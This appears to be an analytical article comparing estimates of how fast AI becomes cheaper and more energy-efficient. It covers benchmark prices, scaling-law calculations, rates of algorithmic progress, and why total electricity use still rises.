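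These figures are closer to those of Gundlach and colleagues, partly because both groups include every token in a reasoning model's cost and start in 2024. But the agreement is loose, since one of the two rates is above the range of 5 to 10 and the other is below it. The halving times also apply only to the part of the cost above a fitted floor, so the total cost falls more slowly. On GPQA Diamond, the cost dropped early and then levelled off.

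The human expert has a larger effect on cost. If no model can solve a problem, solving it costs the expert's fee, so the average cost falls sharply when a new model solves problems that previously needed a person. The average cost of an AIME problem was $14.01 with GPT-4o and an expert available, and $2.03 with o3-mini and an expert. Most of that saving presumably comes from paying the expert less often. Reasoning models were the main cause of progress on AIME, even though they cost more per token. Without them, the final cost would have been about five times as high.

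### The rising price of the best score

While a fixed score gets cheaper to reach, the cost of running the highest-scoring model rises by an estimated factor of 3 to 18 a year. Gundlach and colleagues explain that if inference becomes ten times cheaper but a slightly higher score takes a hundred times as much inference, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one. The estimate is based on very few models, since only seven set records on GPQA Diamond and five on each of the other tests.

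They also estimated how much of the progress came with higher spending. Among the best-value models, scores on GPQA Diamond rose by 1.30 logits a year, enough to raise a score of 50% to 79%. At a fixed price, scores rose by 0.68 logits a year, enough to raise 50% to 66%, so about half of the progress was associated with higher prices. The share was much smaller on SWE-bench Verified (19%) and AIME (15%), perhaps because reinforcement learning improved those skills without directly raising the cost of an answer.

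The estimate of one half is sensitive to which models are compared. Adjusting for price did not change the rate of progress among the seven record-setting models, though seven are too few for a firm conclusion. The researchers also compare the record-setters' trend of 1.00 with the adjusted trend of 0.68, which would put the share at about a third.

### More spending or larger tasks

Ryan Greenblatt argues in Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* that rising costs are less worrying if the tasks have also grown. He reserves "inference scaling" for cases where a model gains ability by using more computation relative to what a person would cost for the same task. Suppose an agent spends $2 on a job that would cost $100 to give to a person, and a later agent spends $16 on a job that would cost $800. Spending has risen eightfold but is still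 2% of the human cost, and this kind of growth can continue. If the later agent instead spent $16 on the original job, it would be spending 16% of the human cost, and another eightfold increase would make it more expensive than the person.

By this definition, the rising record price in *The Price of Progress* is inference scaling. The questions on a fixed test don't get larger, so a person would charge about the same to answer them each year. Some of the extra spending may go to hard questions that earlier models failed, but the published totals can't show how much.

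A fall in price matters less when a model already costs a tiny share of what a human expert would charge. The median price among the best-value models was $0.08 for all of GPQA Diamond, while an expert would charge at least $25 for a single question, based on figures from Erol and colleagues. Record-setting models cost more than the median, and running SWE-bench Verified can cost thousands of dollars.

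The evidence is less clear for agents, whose tasks have grown longer. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, the philosopher Toby Ord used a chart from the organisation METR. METR measures the length of task, in human working time, that an agent can complete half the time. Ord divided the cost of reaching a given length by that length to get an hourly rate. At their most economical points, the models ranged from $0.40 an hour for Grok 4 to $40 for o3, compared with $120 for a software engineer. Near the limit of its ability, o3 cost $350 an hour. Models that could handle longer tasks also tended to have higher hourly rates, which Ord considers moderate evidence that some of the progress came from unsustainable spending.

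Greenblatt disagrees and suspects that most progress in 2025 came from completing larger tasks at a similar share of the human cost. He offers no measurements, and his charts use invented data. Ord uses real data, but his chart covers few models, and METR had estimated the costs of OpenAI's newer models from those of the older o1. The costs are also spending limits, and an agent that succeeds may use much less than its limit, so his hourly rates are probably too high.

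The price of a fixed score cannot settle this dispute because it leaves out tasks that no earlier model could do at any price. METR (2026) notes that this price would capture all progress only if each new model did the same things as the last for much less money. It cites McFadyen and colleagues, who found that newer models improve mainly in reliability and in the range of tasks they can do, and less in efficiency.

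### Prices in 2026

Results from autumn 2026 show the same two trends. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra's score on its combined index at about 15% of the cost per task. Sol's tokens cost a fifth as much as GPT-6 Astra's, so most of the saving came from the lower price per token and the rest from using fewer or cheaper kinds of tokens. The larger GPT-6.2 Astra scored five points higher, at about $4 per task according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026).

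That sevenfold saving within a few months is a poor basis for a yearly rate, because much of it was available before the new release. Sol belongs to a cheaper line of models, and its previous version had scored only two points lower at the same token prices.

The ARC-AGI tests, sets of unfamiliar puzzles, come with published costs. In December 2025, ARC Prize (2025) listed Claude Opus 4.5 at 37.6% on the second version for $2.20 per task, while the winner of its competition scored 24% for $0.20. The third version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of games whose rules a player has to discover. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, gives the cost of a full run at several levels of reasoning effort, with two kinds of supporting software:

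| Reasoning effort | Model keeps only its own notes | Software also preserves its reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

More reasoning made the whole run cheaper, probably because a model that works out the rules sooner wastes fewer moves. Changing the software, with the same model and token prices, also saved money and raised the score far more than extra reasoning did. The price of a score therefore depends on the whole system, and a study that tests each model with only one set-up can miss large savings.

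Human testers still cost less than these runs. ARC Prize paid them about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses, so the cheapest run cost as much as about 1,360 human attempts.

### What a price contains besides energy

Electricity is a small part of most token prices. At 3 joules per token, as in the earlier server example, a million tokens take 0.83 kilowatt-hours, which costs about $0.17 at $0.20 per kilowatt-hour. OpenAI charges $10 for a million output tokens from GPT-6.2 Sol. The model's true energy use is unknown, but even at 6 joules per token, electricity would make up only about 3% of the price. Energy is also a small part of the price of human labour. ARC Prize calculated that the energy a tester's brain used on one game would cost 0.067 cents as electricity, about 1/19,000 of the fee.

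The rest of the price covers chips, buildings, staff, research and any profit. Faster service also costs more, because it requires smaller batches. A company may also sell below cost to win customers. Gundlach and colleagues excluded models with a price of zero because they believed these were mostly promotional offers, but they could not detect partial subsidies.

A fall in price can therefore come from a cheaper chip that uses just as much electricity, or from a smaller profit with no technical change. Prices dropped suddenly for models scoring 40% to 60% on GPQA Diamond but not for comparable open models, and Gundlach and colleagues suspect that smaller profits were the cause. Epoch AI found no clear evidence of shrinking margins in its own data. Competition can shrink margins only until prices approach costs.

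Prices are still useful evidence about efficiency, because a model that needs fewer operations or serves more users on each chip saves both money and energy. The evidence is best for open models sold by several providers, since it is unlikely that all of them would cut margins or subsidise customers at the same rate for years. A single company's price cut, such as OpenAI's 20% cut in token prices between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, could come from greater efficiency, lower margins or subsidies.

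## How loss laws and falling energy per task fit together

A developer can use a gain in efficiency either to save resources or to build a better model. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) calls the saving an "access effect" and the improvement a "performance effect". The saving widens access because more people can afford a given level of performance. For example, an image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 cost $5 to train to the same accuracy in 2021.

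The same efficiency gain in language models looks small in scaling laws, which describe how far the loss falls, and large in studies of the energy or price needed to reach a fixed ability. Suppose a developer can do four times as much useful computation per joule as DeepMind could when it trained Chinchilla. The developer could then match Chinchilla's loss with 75% less energy. If it used the original amount of energy instead, the extra compute would remove 19% of the reducible loss, according to the published Chinchilla equation. Only 0.25 of Chinchilla's 1.94 nats of loss are reducible, so the total loss would fall by 2.4%.

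### Halving the reducible loss on a fixed energy budget

The published exponents are 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for training tokens. Halving the reducible loss means halving both penalties in the equation:

1. Halving the model penalty takes 2^(1/0.34), or 7.7, times as many parameters.
2. Halving the data penalty takes 2^(1/0.28), or 11.9, times as many tokens.
3. Training compute is proportional to the product of the two, so it grows about 91-fold.

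Running the new model takes only 7.7 times as many operations per token, because the extra text adds operations only during training.

Suppose that chips and algorithms together raise useful computation per joule fourfold each year, with a better algorithm counted as extra computation under the old recipe. The original training energy would then cover the larger run after ln 91 / ln 4, or 3.3 years. Energy per token would return to its original level after ln 7.7 / ln 4, or 1.5 years. After 3.3 years, the better model would use about a twelfth of the energy per token that the old model used at the start.

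The corrected constants of Besiroglu and colleagues change some of these results much more than others:

| | Published constants | Corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters needed to halve the reducible loss | × 7.7 | × 7.3 |
| Training tokens needed | × 11.9 | × 6.7 |
| Training compute needed | × 91 | × 49 |
| Years until the same training energy is enough | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| Years until energy per token is back to its old level | 1.5 | 1.4 |
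| Chinchilla's total loss before and after, nats | 1.94 and 1.81 | 1.97 and 1.90 |
| Training compute needed to lower Chinchilla's loss by 0.1 nats | × 30 | × 300 |
| Years until the same training energy is enough for that | 2.4 | 4.1 |

Under the corrected exponents, halving the loss above the floor takes less compute, but the corrected equation also has a higher floor, so less of the loss can be removed. Lowering the loss by 0.1 nats therefore takes ten times as much compute under the corrected constants as under the published ones. A forecast of when a particular loss will become affordable depends heavily on the floor, which is one of the least certain parts of the fit.

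The compute needed to halve the reducible loss also depends on the compute exponent. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports an exponent of 0.093 for small transformers trained with a different tokenizer and dataset, compared with 0.154 for the published Chinchilla constants. At 0.093, halving the reducible loss takes about 1,700 times as much compute, or 5.4 years at the assumed rate.

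### Adding efficiency growth to the loss law

Lu (2025), in *The Race to Efficiency*, builds the passage of time into the equation itself. Lu assumes that a developer uses a constant amount of power and that efficiency doubles γ times a year. Adding up the computation over t years and substituting the total into a power law gives:

**L(t) = L₀ × [1 + (2^(γt) − 1)/(γ ln 2)]^(−κ)**

L₀ is the starting loss and κ is the exponent for compute. The term in brackets is the total computation accumulated so far divided by the computation that produced the starting loss, which Lu sets at one year's worth.

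With κ at 0.048, lowering the loss from 1 nat to 0.68 takes about 3,000 years if efficiency never improves, 20 years if it doubles every two years, and about six if it doubles twice a year. But this version has no irreducible loss. The two Chinchilla fits put irreducible loss at 1.69 and 1.82 nats per token, far above the 0.68 target, so by those fits no improvement in efficiency would make the target reachable on ordinary text.

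In the 2026 paper, Lu applies the formula only to the reducible loss. With the published Chinchilla exponent, halving that loss takes 90 years if efficiency stays constant, 10 years if it doubles every two years, and 3.5 years if it doubles twice a year. The last case has the same fourfold yearly rate as the worked example. It takes slightly longer than the example's 3.3 years because Lu's total includes computation from the earlier, less efficient years.

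The formula's accuracy depends on the value of γ. Lu derives a value of 0.75 doublings a year from Hernandez and Brown's image-classifier result, and 4.1 from a 280-fold fall in the price of GPT-3.5-level answers over two years. Those values would put the halving 7.4 and 2.0 years away, respectively. Lu warns that the two are not comparable. The price figure is a particularly poor choice here because it measures the cost of running models, while the equation depends on the efficiency of training them.

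### How quickly training has become more efficient

Hernandez and Brown's 44-fold gain between 2012 and 2019 equals about 1.7-fold a year, but the rate depends on the accuracy target they chose. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) made similar estimates at several accuracy levels. The training compute needed to reach 60% accuracy on ImageNet halved every 7.7 months, and the compute needed to reach 84% halved every 5.4 months. For 88%, the halving time was 0.67 months, which would mean a 250,000-fold gain each year. Presumably few models had reached that accuracy, so small differences between them could produce an extreme rate.

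In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated the rate for language models by adding two terms to the Chinchilla equation:

**L = E + A/(N q_N)^α + B/(D q_D)^β**

The terms q_N and q_D measure how well a recipe uses parameters and data. If q_N is 2, a model performs like one with twice as many parameters. Ho and colleagues assumed that both terms grow exponentially with time and fitted the equation to hundreds of published models. They found that the compute needed for a given performance fell by a factor of about three each year.

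*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) objects that the data do not fully record a recipe's quality, and that developers choose their compute partly on the basis of that quality. If developers with the best methods also use the most compute, a regression can easily mix up the effects of the two. Ho, in Epoch AI's 2026 newsletter *The least understood driver of AI progress*, calls this potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal" and accepts that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower.

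Experiments avoid this problem because the researcher chooses the compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compares transformers with LSTMs, the recurrent networks that preceded them, using models with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. It treats the gain from a new method as a function f(C) of the compute budget C, so the new method needs C/f(C) operations to match what the old one achieves with C. Transformers needed 7.9 times less compute than LSTMs to reach an easy loss target and 29 times less to reach a harder one.

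These curves, extended to typical 2023 budgets, give a total gain of 3,360-fold since 2012, or 2.1-fold a year. Switching from LSTMs to transformers accounts for a factor of 352, and moving from Kaplan's split between parameters and data to Chinchilla's accounts for a factor of 3.7, though both gains depend on the budget. Everything else the study counts contributes a factor of only 2.6 over the eleven years. The extrapolation is very long, however, because the LSTM runs used less than a hundred-thousandth of the 2023 budget.

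If the result holds, a developer who never increased training compute got far less from better algorithms. At 10¹⁶ operations, the gain over the whole period might have been only 20-fold. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme case with the formula capability = min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing until the developer buys more compute. The worked example above, like Lu's formula, assumes that efficiency grows at the same rate at every level of training compute.

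The choice of baseline also affects the rate. Successive mixture-of-experts transformers with growing budgets improve by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but have a constant twofold advantage over dense transformers.

Other recent estimates are much higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts models on a common capability scale and estimates how much less training compute later models needed to reach the same capability. Its main estimate is a sixfold reduction per year, with intervals that run from 2-fold to 50-fold across model families, and a simpler regression gives a 20-fold reduction. There were too few models to test whether the gains depended on scale.

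*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tracks the least training compute that any model had needed to reach each score. That compute fell 60-fold a year by a weighted average across scores, and 16-fold by the median. These figures measure how fast developers catch up with an ability that already exists, and such estimates can depend on very few models. Ho's example is GPT-5, which matched Grok 4 about a month later with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Continued for a year, that rate would give a gain of over 200-million-fold.

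Ho's own best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50 times. He attributes much of it to better data. Distillation can also inflate such estimates, because researchers usually count only the small model's training and leave out the larger teacher model. DistilBERT, for instance, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute.

In September 2026, Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author named Han published an experiment, *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They trained models with recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ operations, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. Newer data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and newer recipes cut it by 3.7. Together they cut it about 15-fold over six years, or 1.57-fold a year, well below the 44-fold product of the two separate gains. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in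 AI* reports a similar shortfall, where changes whose separate gains multiply to 21.7 gave a combined gain of 7.9. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering matters less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from poorer text as well.

### The yearly rates side by side

| Measure | Improvement per year | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability density | 11 to 12 | 2023–2025 | Tsinghua University |
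| Accuracy per joule | 4.2 | 2023–2025 | Saad-Falcon and colleagues |
| Accuracy per joule, model part | 1.8 | 2023–2025 | Saad-Falcon and colleagues |
| Price at a fixed score | 5 to 10 | 2024–2025 | Gundlach and colleagues |
| Price at a fixed score, algorithmic part | 3 | 2024–2025 | Gundlach and colleagues |
| Training compute, image classifiers | 1.7 | 2012–2019 | Hernandez and Brown |
| Training compute, language models, from published results | 3 | 2012–2023 | Ho and colleagues |
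| Training compute, language models, from experiments | 2.1 | 2012–2023 | *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* |
| Training compute, small models, data and recipe | 1.6 | 2019–2025 | *Pretraining progress is mostly data* |
| Training compute to match an existing ability | 6 to 60 | recent models | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*; MIRI |

The yearly rates for accuracy per joule are calculated by spreading an 18-fold gain over two years. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also describe the gain as taking 16 months, which would raise the yearly rates to 8.7-fold overall and 2.3-fold for the part due to models. Either way, the rate for models is below the threefold yearly rate of algorithmic progress from Gundlach and colleagues, who described their yearly rate as similar to the 3.1-fold gain from models over the full two years.

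Density grows fastest partly because it counts parameters and ignores the number of tokens in an answer. If a model has a twelfth of the parameters but generates six times as many tokens, it saves only half the operations. Density also tracks the best model at each date, as does the price study's main sample. Density is a good guide to when a model with a given score will fit in a phone's memory, but a poor guide to how much battery the model will use.

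Accuracy per joule rises both when answers become more accurate and when they use less energy. Forecasts of electricity use per answer should therefore start from the 5.9-fold fall in energy alone, which is 2.4-fold a year rather than 4.2-fold, although even that rate comes from chips answering one question at a time.

Price is more useful for predicting when a buyer will switch from an old model to a cheaper one. It can mislead about energy because it includes profit and the cost of chips. Some of the fall in price also reflects extra spending on training. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites an estimate that 10 to 100 times as much training compute can cut the compute needed for each answer about tenfold. A study that measures only the answers would record the tenfold gain but leave out the extra training compute.

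Training-side rates are suited to forecasting how soon a smaller developer can reproduce a leading model. They probably overstate how quickly someone with a small, fixed budget will improve. The loss equation is the best tool for deciding whether a larger run of the same training recipe is worth its cost, but it doesn't predict when progress will happen.

Multiplying the price study's algorithmic factor of 3 by the 1.4-fold yearly rise in chips' energy efficiency that Epoch AI reported in 2024 gives about the fourfold rate used in the worked example. Training-side rates vary widely. With the same chip trend, halving the reducible loss on a fixed energy budget would take 1.7 years at Ho's tenfold rate, 4.2 years at 2.1-fold and 5.7 years at 1.57-fold.

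### Pooling the estimates

Tadepalli needed a single efficiency rate for an economist's model of AI research. Tadepalli's paper asks whether AI systems that do AI research could keep accelerating progress with no additional chips or human staff. In the model, they can only if they take over new research tasks quickly enough and also do each task with less and less computation.

Tadepalli combines four estimates of efficiency growth by averaging their logarithms:

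| Estimate | Yearly factor | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic part of the price fall, open models on GPQA Diamond | 3.2 | 1/2 |
| Training compute, language models | 2.7 | 1/6 |
| Training compute, image classifiers | 2.5 | 1/6 |
| Training gains that do not depend on scale | 1.1 | 1/6 |

The result is 0.92 log points, or 2.5-fold a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. The price estimate gets the most weight because the model uses the efficiency of running AI systems, not of training them. The last row uses an older total from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (6,930-fold instead of 3,360-fold), but this doesn't affect the result because the scale-independent part is 2.6-fold in both versions.

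Progress accelerates only if efficiency grows faster than research effort. Tadepalli measures growth in research effort by staff growth at leading laboratories, which is about 2.4-fold a year. The pooled rate of efficiency growth is barely higher. When Tadepalli drew the uncertain inputs at random many times, progress kept accelerating in 49% of cases, though Tadepalli explicitly declines to treat this share as a probability. Uncertainty about efficiency growth alone accounted for 45% of the variation in the outcome.

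The pooled rate depends as much on how the estimates are weighted as on the estimates themselves. Leaving out the lowest estimate would raise the rate to about 3.0, while the 1.8-fold gain in accuracy per joule that comes from models would fall below the threshold. The lowest estimate may also deserve more weight, because the scenario holds the supply of chips fixed and the other language-model training estimate probably includes gains that appeared only because budgets were growing.

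### Why total electricity use can rise

Total electricity use is the number of tasks multiplied by the average energy per task. If each task takes a quarter of the energy it did a year earlier, total use still rises when people run more than four times as many tasks or switch to tasks that take much more energy.

Suppose a service answers a billion chats a day at 0.73 watt-hours each, the average implied by the *Joule* study of AI inference. It uses 0.73 gigawatt-hours a day. A year later, each kind of task takes a quarter as much energy, and users send two billion chats a day, which take 0.37 gigawatt-hours. They also send 100 million requests a day to software agents. If each request takes 32 times as much energy as a chat, the ratio that the SIMPLE law gave for a typical coding request with caching, the agents add 0.58 gigawatt-hours. The daily total has risen by 30%, even though each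 kind of task takes less energy than before.

Gundlach and colleagues found the same effect in the cost of testing models. The price of reaching a fixed score fell steeply, but the average cost of running a test stayed level or rose because developers released larger models that reasoned for longer.

Spending on computation suggests that use is growing quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its compute spending is growing fourfold a year, and OpenAI's is growing threefold.

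Epoch AI's earlier hardware trends allow a rough conversion from spending to electricity. If a dollar buys 1.3 times as much computation each year and chips perform 1.4 times as many operations per joule, a fourfold increase in spending buys 5.2 times as many operations and uses about 3.7 times as much electricity. The same calculation gives 2.8 times for OpenAI. These are estimates, and the true growth would be lower if a chip shortage raised rental prices. The spending covers training and research as well as answers to users.

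If energy per task falls fourfold in a year, a 3.7-fold rise in electricity use would mean about 15 times as much work. Cheaper answers probably lead to some of that extra use, but better models also attract users and make longer tasks worthwhile. Spending figures cannot separate these causes.

Scaling laws help explain why developers do not simply use less energy as efficiency improves. With energy use held constant, a fourfold gain in efficiency lowers the loss of a model like Chinchilla by only 2.4%, so a developer who wants faster progress from pretraining must also use more energy. Tadepalli cites 4.5-fold annual growth in the training compute of leading models. With chip efficiency improving 1.4-fold a year, the energy for the largest training runs would grow about 3.2-fold a year. That trend may not have continued, since Epoch AI notes in its newsletter that capabilities improved over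 the preceding year without much growth in training compute.
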